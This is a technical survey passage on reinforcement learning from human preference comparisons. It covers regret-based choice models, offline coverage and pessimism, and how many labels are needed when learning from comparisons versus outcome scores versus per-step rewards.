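$$P_{\text{sum}}(h_1\succ h_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{h_1} r-\sum_{h_2} r\Big),\qquad P_{\text{regret}}(h_1\succ h_2)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(h_2)-\text{regret}(h_1)\big).$$

Suppose the robot is five steps from the exit, so $V^*=-5$. Two steps towards the exit earn −2 and leave it three steps away, so the regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. Two steps away from the exit also earn −2 but leave it seven steps away, so the regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. The sum-of-rewards model predicts that people choose each segment half the time, while the regret model predicts that they choose the segment towards the exit 98% of the time.

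#### Decisions and luck

When chance affects the results, the regret model uses $\sum_t\,[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)]$ instead, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ and then behaving as well as possible. This sum measures the quality of the decisions, regardless of luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket may be a poor decision even if the ticket wins a large reward.

When people always choose the run with the higher sum of rewards, their choices don't reveal whether a gamble is worth taking, as with the earlier gamble between answers A and C. Choices based on regret do reveal it. Suppose a gamble pays either a prize or −10 with equal probability, and the safe alternative pays 0. If the prize is 11, people who judge by regret prefer a gambling run to the safe run, whether the gamble won or lost. If the prize is 9, they prefer the safe run to either gambling run.

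Adding up rewards can also give a lucky action too much credit. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a gamble that succeeds 10% of the time but happened to succeed in three runs out of five in a small dataset. The usual model splits the credit for a good run between the gamble and the state it led to, so it rates the gamble above a safe action that is better on average. The paper's method instead makes the reward for a step depend on what happened next, then averages that reward over what happens next in a larger set of unlabelled runs.

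#### What each model can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine the best policies, for any fixed segment length, with or without noise. The segments people like best have zero regret, which means they contain only best actions, so they show what to do in every state. This is the second sense of "replace", since the reward function may remain unknown.

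They also show that comparisons based on sums can fail when choices are noiseless, when episodes vary in length (as in the maze), or when segments have only one step and the discount factor is unknown. A single step gives no information about how much later rewards should count, although the best policy may depend on this.

#### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid to see which model describes people better. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. The van also loses 1 for each move, or 2 on brick, while coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Participants recruited online learned the rules by driving the van, with the rewards expressed as dollars. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 because of their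 answers to a comprehension test and 35 who had ever preferred hitting a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

The researchers scored each model by its log loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. The sum-of-rewards model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they typically gave the actual choices probabilities of about 54% and 57%. The regret model fits the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

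A more flexible model let the data set the weight of each part of the regret formula:

| | Value of starting state | Rewards in segment | Value of final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People clearly considered where a segment ended, but gave about half as much weight to where it began. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model of choice that adds the anticipated value of the final state to the rewards and ignores the starting state. It shows that a learner can infer a person's goals from choices made this way, even if the person has mistaken beliefs about what will happen next. The fit to people's choices lies about halfway between this model and the regret model. When Knox and colleagues used a formula similar to Marklund and Van Roy's to learn rewards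 from their human data, the regret model did as well or better.

The researchers also trained policies on the learned rewards and scored them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 1. With all the comparisons, both models led to scores above 0.9. With about 90 comparisons or fewer, the regret model reached that level more often. But the researchers had collected extra comparisons specifically to help the sum-of-rewards model, some of them with segments that ended early. Without the early-ending segments, the policy from the sum-of-rewards model scored −12.7 and the one from the regret model scored 0.999, so the error that keeps the robot in the maze also occurred with real human choices.

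The regret model assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it. These participants had practised the game and knew its rewards, and Knox and colleagues expect the assumption to hold less well for people with less expertise. Developers could try to make people's judgements fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways to do this: showing people the relevant quantities, training them to follow a given model, and changing the question. Changing the question had a significant effect only in some settings.

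### What happens if the learner assumes the wrong model?

Most methods assume that people judge a segment of behaviour by its total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret, these methods learn an approximation to the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other, and the regret of a segment is minus the sum of the advantages along it.

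In the maze, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the exit and −2 for a step away. These values match the shaped rewards in the first table because using the advantage as a reward amounts to potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. The best policy therefore stays the same. The robot also learns faster, because it receives the penalty for a wrong step immediately instead of through a longer route later. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the sum-of-rewards assumption works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

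The mistake can do harm when the learned advantages are only approximate. Preferences between segments of equal length don't determine a constant added to every step. If the learned numbers are too high by more than 1 per step, the robot can increase its total by stepping away and back, so it never leaves. If every loop has a negative total, the robot will try to end the episode even in a task where it should keep going. The constant would do no harm if the robot took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. Knox and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,080 simulated runs. The approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the researchers' hypothesis about loops with positive totals correctly predicted which would do better.

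Applying the regret model to choices based on summed rewards seems to be a worse mistake than applying the sum-of-rewards model to choices based on regret. It gave poorer results in the 2022 simulations by Knox and colleagues.

Even a perfectly learned advantage is a poor guide once the environment changes. If someone blocks the exit and opens another on the opposite side, the old advantages still penalise the robot for walking away from the blocked exit. Optimising the true reward of −1 per step would lead it to the new exit.

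Whether the scores are rewards or advantages hardly matters for a language model that gives a single answer, since the answer with the highest reward also has the highest advantage. It matters more in a conversation. Developers often train each reply as if the conversation ended there, which ignores later turns if the scores are rewards. If the scores are advantages, the person who compared the replies has already taken later turns into account. Knox and colleagues favour the advantage interpretation, but their experimental evidence comes from grid worlds.

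### Learning the policy without the reward

If comparisons contain information about the advantage, a learner can use them to train a policy directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this by adding a bonus for randomness, with weight $\alpha$, to the usual objective. The best policy under this objective satisfies $A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. Putting this into the regret model gives a loss for each comparison that contains no reward function:

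$$-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{h^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{h^-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big),$$

where $h^+$ is the preferred segment and $h^-$ the rejected one. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and a policy goes left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. For segments of one step, the formula then predicts that people prefer left to right 80% of the time. Training adjusts the policy until its predictions fit the choices. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so there is no free constant that could keep the robot in the maze.

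Hejna and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy for this objective if it has unlimited comparisons based on regret. DPO is the special case in which segments have one step and start from the same state. They tested their method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. The data came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program labelled the segments by regret. With one comparison for every two segments, the method did better on five of the six tasks than one that first learns a reward. When the policies worked from images, the two methods performed about equally well on most tasks, but theirs took 10.2 hours to train instead of 16.5 and had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

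Those labels fitted the method's assumption perfectly, so human labels are a harder test. The results were mixed on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. The direct method scored 109 against 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels may not follow the regret model, because they came from one person who applied rules planned in advance.

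The method also requires the developer to know how much the judges discount later rewards. With a limited dataset, many policies can minimise the loss, including some that favour actions nobody compared. Hejna and colleagues therefore give less weight to the rejected segments in the loss, which favours policies that stick to actions in the dataset.

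## What must a fixed set of comparisons contain?

With unlimited comparisons, a learner can measure every difference in reward that matters, but a fixed dataset may contain hundreds of comparisons for some answers, a few for others and none for most. The reward model still scores every answer, and training steers the policy towards the highest scores. If a rarely compared answer scores too high by chance, the policy is likely to end up giving that answer.

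### How a lucky answer wins

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. People compare B with A 100 times and choose B 73 times. They compare C with A only three times, and by chance C wins all three. With A's score fixed at 0, a Bradley–Terry fit gives B a score of 0.99. It would give C an infinite score, so suppose the developer limits scores to between −3 and 3. C then gets a score of 3, and a policy that maximises the score always gives C, the worst answer.

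C wins a single comparison with A 27% of the time, so the chance of three wins in a row is about 2%. But if there are 50 answers as bad as C, each compared with A three times, the chance that at least one wins all three is about 62%, and one is enough to mislead the policy. More labels for A and B wouldn't help. With 10,000 of them, the developer would know B's reward to within a few hundredths, but C's score would still be 3.

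*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that this kind of failure can occur in a dataset of any size. Its example has four answers and a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the features are flattery, with a weight of −1, and a worked example, with a weight of 0.1. One comparison is between answers 2 and 3, and all the others are between answers 1 and 2.

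| Answer | Flattery | Worked example | True reward | Fitted score if answer 2 beats answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Answer 2 wins its single comparison with answer 3 about 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted weight on flattery is as large as the developer's limit allows, and the policy gives answer 1 instead of answer 4. The average loss is at least 0.1 no matter how many times people compare answers 1 and 2.

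Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, running the simulation 100 times at each size. As the data grew, the fitted reward became more accurate on the kinds of pairs in the dataset, but the policy remained poor. A developer who tested the reward model on more comparisons of the same kind would notice little wrong, because nearly all of them would be between answers 1 and 2.

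The design is extreme because the dataset contains only one comparison between answers 2 and 3, however large it grows. If such comparisons made up even 1% of the data, a large enough dataset would fix the error. But a language model can give so many different answers that some features will be rare in any dataset.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage describes how well the data includes the outcomes that a policy would produce. The simplest measure is a density ratio. If $P_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces trajectory $\tau$, and $\mu(\tau)$ is the probability of drawing that trajectory from the source of the data, then

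$$C(\pi)=\max_\tau \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

If a policy gives an answer 90% of the time and that answer makes up 3% of the data, the ratio for that answer is 30. A maximum ratio of 1 means that every answer is as common in the data as in the policy's output. If the policy can produce an answer that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite.

For policies that always give the same answer to a prompt, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses an average over prompts instead of a maximum. It averages 1 divided by the probability of the policy's answer in the data. If that probability is 50% for half the prompts and 1% for the other half, the average is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. The paper bounds the loss of a pessimistic policy by $2\sqrt{C-1}$ times a measure of the estimation error, where $C$ is this average for the best policy. If $C$ is 51, the multiplier is about 14.

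Density ratios can make coverage look worse than it is when answers share features. Nobody compared answer 4 in the example above, so its ratio is infinite. But answer 4 differs from answer 3 in the same way that answer 1 differs from answer 2, and people compared answers 1 and 2 many times. Zhu and colleagues measure coverage by features. On their measure, the data covers answer 4 almost as well as if every comparison had been between answers 3 and 4.

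### Judging policies by their worst case

Pessimism protects against lucky scores by taking account of how uncertain each one is. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable.
2. Keep every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well, meaning that its log-likelihood is within some margin of the best.
3. Work out each policy's value under the kept reward function that is worst for it, and choose the policy for which this worst case is highest.

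The table applies this to answers A, B and C with a margin of 4. This margin keeps any reward function under which the labels are at least 1/55 as probable as they are under the best fit.

| Answer | Comparisons with A | True reward | Best fit | Range among kept reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Won 73 of 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.38 to 1.67 |
| C | Won 3 of 3 | −1 | 3 | −1.09 to 3 |

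Three wins are weak evidence, so C's range is wide. B has the best worst case, and the pessimistic policy chooses it.

These ranges measure rewards relative to A. Some such reference is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build it into an algorithm called FREEHAND. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of kept reward functions and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference distribution of trajectories, FREEHAND returns

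$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

Zhan and colleagues recommend using the trajectories on one side of the compared pairs as the reference. A policy that copied the behaviour behind those trajectories would score zero under every reward function, so the chosen policy's worst-case score is at least zero. If the true reward function is among those kept, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as that behaviour.

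Pessimism also solves the four-answer example. The weight on flattery depends on a single comparison, so answers 1 and 2 have very poor worst cases relative to answer 3. The weight on worked examples depends on all the other comparisons, so the worst case for answer 4 rises towards 0.1 as those comparisons accumulate. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They also prove that, for problems with a given level of coverage, no method can beat the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

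An online learner usually does the opposite. It raises its estimates for uncertain actions so that it will try them and collect data, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An offline learner cannot collect more data, so optimism would only lead it to choose actions it knows little about.

### Why one covered policy is enough

If the true reward function is among those kept, the chosen policy's true value is at least as high as its worst case, which is at least as high as the worst case of any target policy. The loss relative to the target is therefore at most the gap between the target's true value and its worst case. For B, this gap is $1-0.38=0.62$. The uncertainty about C doesn't affect this bound.

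Without pessimism, any policy with an inflated score might be chosen, so the developer needs accurate estimates for every policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this requirement all-policy coverage, as opposed to the single-policy coverage needed with pessimism. Recovering the reward function everywhere is more demanding than finding a good policy. In the example, the policy gives the best answer even though C's reward remains almost unknown.

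However, a pessimistic policy also passes over good answers when there is little evidence for them. If C had a true reward of 3 and won its three comparisons because it was the better answer, the labels would be the same and the policy would still choose B.

Zhan and colleagues turn this argument into a guarantee for reward functions of any form, including neural networks. With $N$ comparisons, FREEHAND's loss relative to a target policy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

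$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many distinct reward functions the developer considers, and $\kappa$ is large when the link function is nearly flat somewhere in the range of possible differences. The guarantee assumes that the link function is known, that rewards are bounded and that the true reward function is one of the candidates. FREEHAND also requires a known model of how the environment responds to actions. A second version estimates that model from the data, which adds a similar term to the bound.

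The coefficient $C_r$ measures coverage. For a candidate reward function $r$ and true reward function $r^*$, let $e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)$ be the error that $r$ makes in the difference in reward between two trajectories. Then

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\pi,\;\tau^1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

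The coefficient $C_r$ is large if some candidate fits the compared pairs well but is inaccurate for the target policy. It is close to the inverse of Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity. With the recommended reference, $C_r$ is at most the square root of the density ratio $C(\pi)$, so a ratio of 30 requires at most 30 times as many comparisons as a ratio of 1. Shared features can make this factor much smaller.

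The data doesn't have to cover the best policy. If it covers only a fairly good one, FREEHAND is guaranteed to do nearly as well as that policy. No purely offline method can remove the need for coverage altogether. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound that depends on coverage and applies to all such methods.

### Is it enough to cover every step?

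Coverage is harder for long trajectories. Suppose a maze has ten junctions and the robot that collected the data turned left or right at random at each. If the best policy always turns left, the density ratio is 2 at every junction, but only one run in 1,024 goes left every time, so the ratio for whole trajectories is $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If the robot saw a reward at each junction, it could learn about the junctions separately and combine the results, so coverage at each junction would be enough.

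Zhan and colleagues prove that this isn't generally true of comparisons between whole runs. Their counterexample amounts to a maze with two junctions and a dataset split equally between two kinds of run, left then right and right then left. One possible reward function gives 1 for each left turn, and the other gives 1 for each right turn.

| Run | In the data? | Return if left pays | Return if right pays |
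|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Left, left | No | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | No | 0 | 2 |

Each turn appears in half the runs at each junction, so the step-by-step ratio is only 2. But every run in the data has a return of 1 under both reward functions, so people choose between runs at random, and no number of labels can reveal which turn earns the reward. Any policy the learner picks has an average loss of 1 across the two reward functions. A single run with the reward recorded at each junction would have shown which turn earns it.

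The counterexample depends on an unusual pattern in the data: a left turn at the first junction is always followed by a right turn at the second. A robot that chose independently at each junction would sometimes go left twice. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* shows that step-by-step coverage is enough when rewards add up along the trajectory and the data comes from one policy whose actions depend only on the current state. Datasets that pool runs from several policies may not meet this condition. For example, one robot that always goes left then right and another that always goes right then left would together produce the counterexample's data.

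Comparing single actions is another way to avoid the problem. Zhan and colleagues analyse the case where people compare two actions in the same state by their optimal advantage, much as in the regret model. The data then has to cover the states that the best policy visits and the actions available there, but not its complete runs. The learner takes the action with the highest estimated advantage, without pessimism. The guarantee assumes that the best action is usually better than the others by a clear margin.

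### Pessimism in practice

Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, an approximation that alternates between two updates. One improves the policy under the current reward function. The other changes the reward function to make the policy look worse relative to the reference, with a penalty for fitting the labels badly.

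RLHF already includes a simpler form of pessimism, the KL penalty, and Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis helps justify it. But a high enough score can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives A 49% of the time, B 50% and C 1%, and the scores are 0, 0.99 and 3 as before. The best policy under the RLHF objective gives C about 10% of the time at $\beta=1$ and about 50% at $\beta=0.5$.

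Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, use a strict limit instead. They train one policy to imitate the data, then forbid any action whose probability under this policy is below a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, C would be forbidden whatever its score. For robots, whose actions are continuous, they allow only actions within a fixed distance of the imitated one. The restriction also makes the reinforcement learning easier, since there are fewer actions to search. On their simulated robot datasets, the method always found policies that outperformed those that had produced the data.

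A KL penalty and a strict limit both treat common answers as well understood, even though they may not be. In the four-answer example, answers 1 and 2 make up nearly all the data, but their scores relative to answer 3 depend on one comparison, and the best answer never appears in the data. Staying close to the data would favour answers 1 and 2, which are the two worst. The full procedure avoids this because it accounts for which differences in reward the comparisons have measured.

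### Choosing what to ask

Sometimes the recorded behaviour is fixed but a person can still answer questions about it. For example, a hospital may have records of past treatments but be unable to experiment on patients, and its doctors could still say which of two recorded treatments went better. In an earlier method, OPRL, a person compares pairs of recorded trajectories, chosen either at random or where the candidate reward functions' predictions of which is better differ most.

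*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking about simulated trajectories instead. Its method, Sim-OPRL, first uses the recordings to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then finds the best policy in this model for each reward function that fits the answers so far. It picks the two policies whose simulated trajectories are hardest to rank given the information collected so far, and a person compares a trajectory from each. After each answer or batch of answers, the method updates the reward functions and repeats the process.

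Sim-OPRL chooses questions about behaviour that might turn out to be best, rather than about the rewards of plainly bad runs. When choosing them, it is optimistic about rewards but pessimistic about the environment model, so it avoids simulating situations unlike any in the recordings. It is pessimistic about both when it computes the final policy.

Pace and colleagues prove that this removes the coverage coefficient from the part of the loss due to errors in the reward. The recordings must still cover the best policy well enough to predict the effects of its actions. The table shows how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best return on a 100-point scale, averaged over six runs. The last column shows an online method, which can test its policies in the real environment.

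| Task | OPRL, choosing uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP (a small test problem) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed fewer comparisons than OPRL on every task, but on the sepsis task it needed three times as many as the online method. All five tasks are simulations, so it is still unclear whether doctors could reliably judge invented patient histories.

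Extra comparisons also can't make up for a poor environment model. If errors in the model alone cause a loss of $\epsilon_T$, the number of comparisons needed for a total loss of $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. For a target total loss of 20 points, a model whose errors cause a loss of 10 points requires four times as many comparisons as a perfect model, and one whose errors cause a loss of 15 points requires sixteen times as many.

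*OPRIDE* (2026), a later method, goes back to choosing pairs from within the dataset, and its guarantee again depends on how well the dataset covers the best policy. The dataset also needs some variety. When Pace and colleagues varied the quality of the recordings on the small test problem, both OPRL and Sim-OPRL generally needed fewer comparisons as the recorded behaviour came closer to the best policy. The exception was a dataset of perfect runs, which had too little variety for the methods to learn the reward from comparisons.

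## How much more data do comparisons need than rewards?

A comparison of two ten-step runs gives one bit of information, while a reward at every step would give twenty numbers. Even so, several theoretical papers conclude that comparisons are hardly worse than rewards. Whether that is right depends partly on whether one counts runs in the environment or questions to people, since an online learner needs both and the two can grow at very different rates.

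### Asking people only when the reward is in doubt

Online learning is a useful benchmark because the learner can collect whatever data it lacks. Wang and colleagues show how to make an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm work with comparisons. Such an algorithm expects a reward for everything it tries, and their Preference-to-Reward interface supplies one:

1. Run a random policy once and keep the trajectory as a fixed reference. Start with the set of all reward functions that the developer considers possible.
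2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, work out how much better than the reference it is under each reward function in the set.
3. If the answers agree to within a small tolerance, return any one of them. Nobody has to answer a question.
4. If they don't agree, have people compare the trajectory with the reference many times, and use the link function to turn the win rate into a difference in reward.
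5. Remove the reward functions that fit the collected answers badly.

Suppose the reward in a maze is a weighted sum of steps taken and coins collected. Once people's answers have determined the two weights, the robot can try thousands of new routes without asking them anything else.

The theorem concerns any algorithm that finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best even when every reward is wrong by up to $g(\epsilon)$. With the interface, the algorithm needs the same number of episodes as it would with true rewards. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most of order

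$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\epsilon)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible differences in reward. The eluder dimension $d$ is roughly the number of times a new trajectory's reward can be hard to predict from the rewards of earlier ones.

For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, where each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and people compare single steps, the theorem gives

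$$\text{episodes}\sim\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2},\qquad \text{questions}\sim\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}.$$

Comparisons require no extra episodes, but they can take a great deal of human time. For a maze with 20 squares, four moves and ten steps, the formulas give about 200 times as many questions as episodes if $\alpha$ is 0.2, the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of 1. If the reward were a weighted sum of five known features, $d$ would be about 5 instead of 80, and there would be fewer questions than episodes. The interface saves the most work when the reward is simple and the environment is hard to learn.

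Wang and colleagues consider two alternatives. Asking people about every episode would make their workload grow with the length of training, and training would have to pause for each answer. Learning the whole reward function beforehand, as in RLHF, requires trajectories that already cover the important behaviour, and collecting those can be as hard as the original problem. They also build comparisons into one specific algorithm, so that the number of questions grows with $d$ rather than $d^3$ when people judge whole runs.

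Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an online learner that receives only one score per run. They prove that the number of runs needed grows no faster than $H^3/\epsilon^2$ times measures of how varied the environment and the candidate functions are, and extend the result to comparisons. This bound assumes returns between 0 and 1. If returns can be as high as $H$, the $H^3/\epsilon^2$ factor becomes $H^5/\epsilon^2$. They also show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail however long training lasts, because a wrong model may keep the policy away from the runs that would correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the reward and the value of each action together.

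### Three kinds of label for a fixed dataset

An offline learner can't ask questions, so the kind of label in its dataset matters more. Ren and Xie compare three kinds in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* Each of the $H$ steps has a reward between 0 and 1, so a run's return is between 0 and $H$. Assuming the dataset covers the best policy well at every step, the table shows how the amount of data needed for a loss of at most $\epsilon$ grows.

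| Label | Labels on two ten-step runs | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| A reward at every step | 20 numbers | At least of order $H^3/\epsilon^2$ trajectories |
| One score per trajectory | 2 numbers | Of order $H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, which no method can improve |
| One comparison per pair | 1 choice | At most of order $H^4/\epsilon^2$ pairs, times constants that depend on the choice model |

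The first row comes from earlier work by Xie and colleagues (2021). If a developer accepts a loss of 10% of the maximum return ($\epsilon=H/10$), then, ignoring constants, a ten-step task takes 1,000 trajectories with a reward at every step or 10,000 with one score each. A hundred-step task takes 10,000 or 1,000,000. The number of labels is the same either way, since 1,000 trajectories with ten rewards each also contain 10,000 labels. Needing more trajectories is therefore a bigger disadvantage of single scores when trajectories are scarce, as with hospital patients, than when they are easy to collect and labelling takes most of the effort.

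#### How OPAC works

Ren and Xie reach the $H^4$ rate with an algorithm they call OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic). The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function $f$ that estimates the return from each action onwards. OPAC also keeps a reward function $r$ that divides each trajectory's score among its steps. It starts with a policy that acts at random and repeats two updates.

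One update chooses the $r$ and $f$ that minimise

$$\text{advantage}(\pi,f)+\beta\,\text{inconsistency}(\pi,r,f)+\beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(Y_i-\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i,a_h^i)\Big)^2.$$

The advantage term measures how much better the policy's actions are than the recorded ones, according to $f$. Minimising this term makes the method pessimistic, because it favours explanations of the data in which the policy does badly. The inconsistency term grows when the value of an action differs from its reward plus the value of what follows. The last term compares each trajectory's score $Y_i$ with the sum of its estimated rewards. A larger $\beta$ makes the pessimistic explanation fit the data more closely.

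The other update multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(f/\eta)$, where $\eta$ controls the size of the change, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. After many rounds, OPAC returns a mixture of all its policies and draws one at random for each episode. To learn from comparisons, OPAC replaces the squared error in the last term with the Bradley–Terry log loss and changes nothing else.

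The loss shrinks like $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the density ratio of the best policy, measured step by step. Step-by-step coverage is enough because it limits how much larger the learned reward's error can be for the best policy than on the data. If the squared error in a run's return averages $E$ over the data, the square of its average error for the best policy is at most $H\,C\,E$. In the earlier maze with ten junctions, $C$ is 2, so the squared error can grow by a factor of at most 20, compared with the 1,024 that the ratio for whole trajectories would allow.

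Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) introduced an earlier form of this inequality in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* Their method fits per-step rewards to the whole-run scores in half the dataset, uses them to label the other half, and then runs any ordinary offline algorithm. They conclude that whole-run scores are no harder to learn from than per-step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in $H$, and suggest that any practical advantage of per-step labels probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms. Ren and Xie's lower bound shows that some of this advantage would remain even with a perfect algorithm.

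#### Where the extra factor of $H$ comes from

The lower bound uses a simple task with $H$ steps and two actions at each step, where no action affects what comes later. The right action is worth $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the wrong one $(1-\Delta)/2$. Each run gets a single label, either $H$ or 0, with probabilities set so that its expected value is the run's return. The recorded runs come from a policy that picks every action at random.

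Suppose a run has ten steps and $\Delta=0.2$, so the right action at each step is worth 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. If every step had its own pass-or-fail label, the right action would pass 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%. With one label for the whole run, a run gets the high label 51% of the time if it took the right action at a given step and 49% if it took the wrong one, because the label also depends on the other nine steps. This gap is a tenth as large, so detecting it takes about a hundred times as many runs.

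In general the gap is $\Delta/H$, which takes about $(H/\Delta)^2$ runs to detect. A learner that can't detect it may lose about $H\Delta$ in total. Setting that loss to $\epsilon$ gives $\Delta=\epsilon/H$, so the number of runs becomes $H^4/\epsilon^2$. Coverage is good and the environment is predictable, so all the difficulty comes from the label. Per-step labels would need only about $H^2/\epsilon^2$ runs on this task. The $H^3$ in the table reflects harder tasks, so the general difference is one factor of $H$ instead of two.

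The result also depends on the label being this noisy. If the score were the exact return, a developer could work out the right actions from roughly $H$ varied runs by solving a set of equations. The $H^4$ rate is a concern for outcomes like "the patient recovered", which depend much more on chance. The constants in the proof are also very small, so the formulas show how the amount of data needed grows with $H$, but not how many runs a developer should collect.

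### Lopsided comparisons

The third row of the table includes constants that depend on the choice model and can be far larger than the extra factor of $H$. They come from the slope of the logistic curve, which is close to zero at large gaps. The last column of the table below gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.5.

| Gap in return | Better run wins | Slope of the curve | Comparisons needed |
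|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

When two runs' returns differ by 10, the worse run wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Lopsided comparisons therefore give little information about the size of the difference, which the learner needs in order to divide the return among the steps.

In Ren and Xie's guarantee, the number of comparisons is multiplied by about

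$$1+\frac{2}{\gamma^2\,\sigma'(\gamma H)},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve and $\gamma$ measures how strongly people's choices respond to the gap. With $\gamma=1$, this is about 300 for five steps and 44,000 for ten. Ren and Xie say that comparisons keep the same leading dependence on $H$ as scores, which is true if one treats the choice model as fixed. But the constants themselves contain $H$, and for a fixed $\gamma$ they grow exponentially with it. Less consistent judges help only up to a point. They make the curve less flat at large gaps, but bring every choice closer to a coin flip. For ten steps, the best compromise still gives a factor of about 450.

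Comparisons probably need less data than the formula gives, because it uses the slope at the largest possible gap in total reward, and most pairs are closer than that. If every reward is a coin flip between 0 and 1, the totals of two ten-step runs typically differ by about 2, where the slope is still 0.1. Ren and Xie do not prove a matching lower bound for comparisons, so it remains open how much of the factor is necessary.

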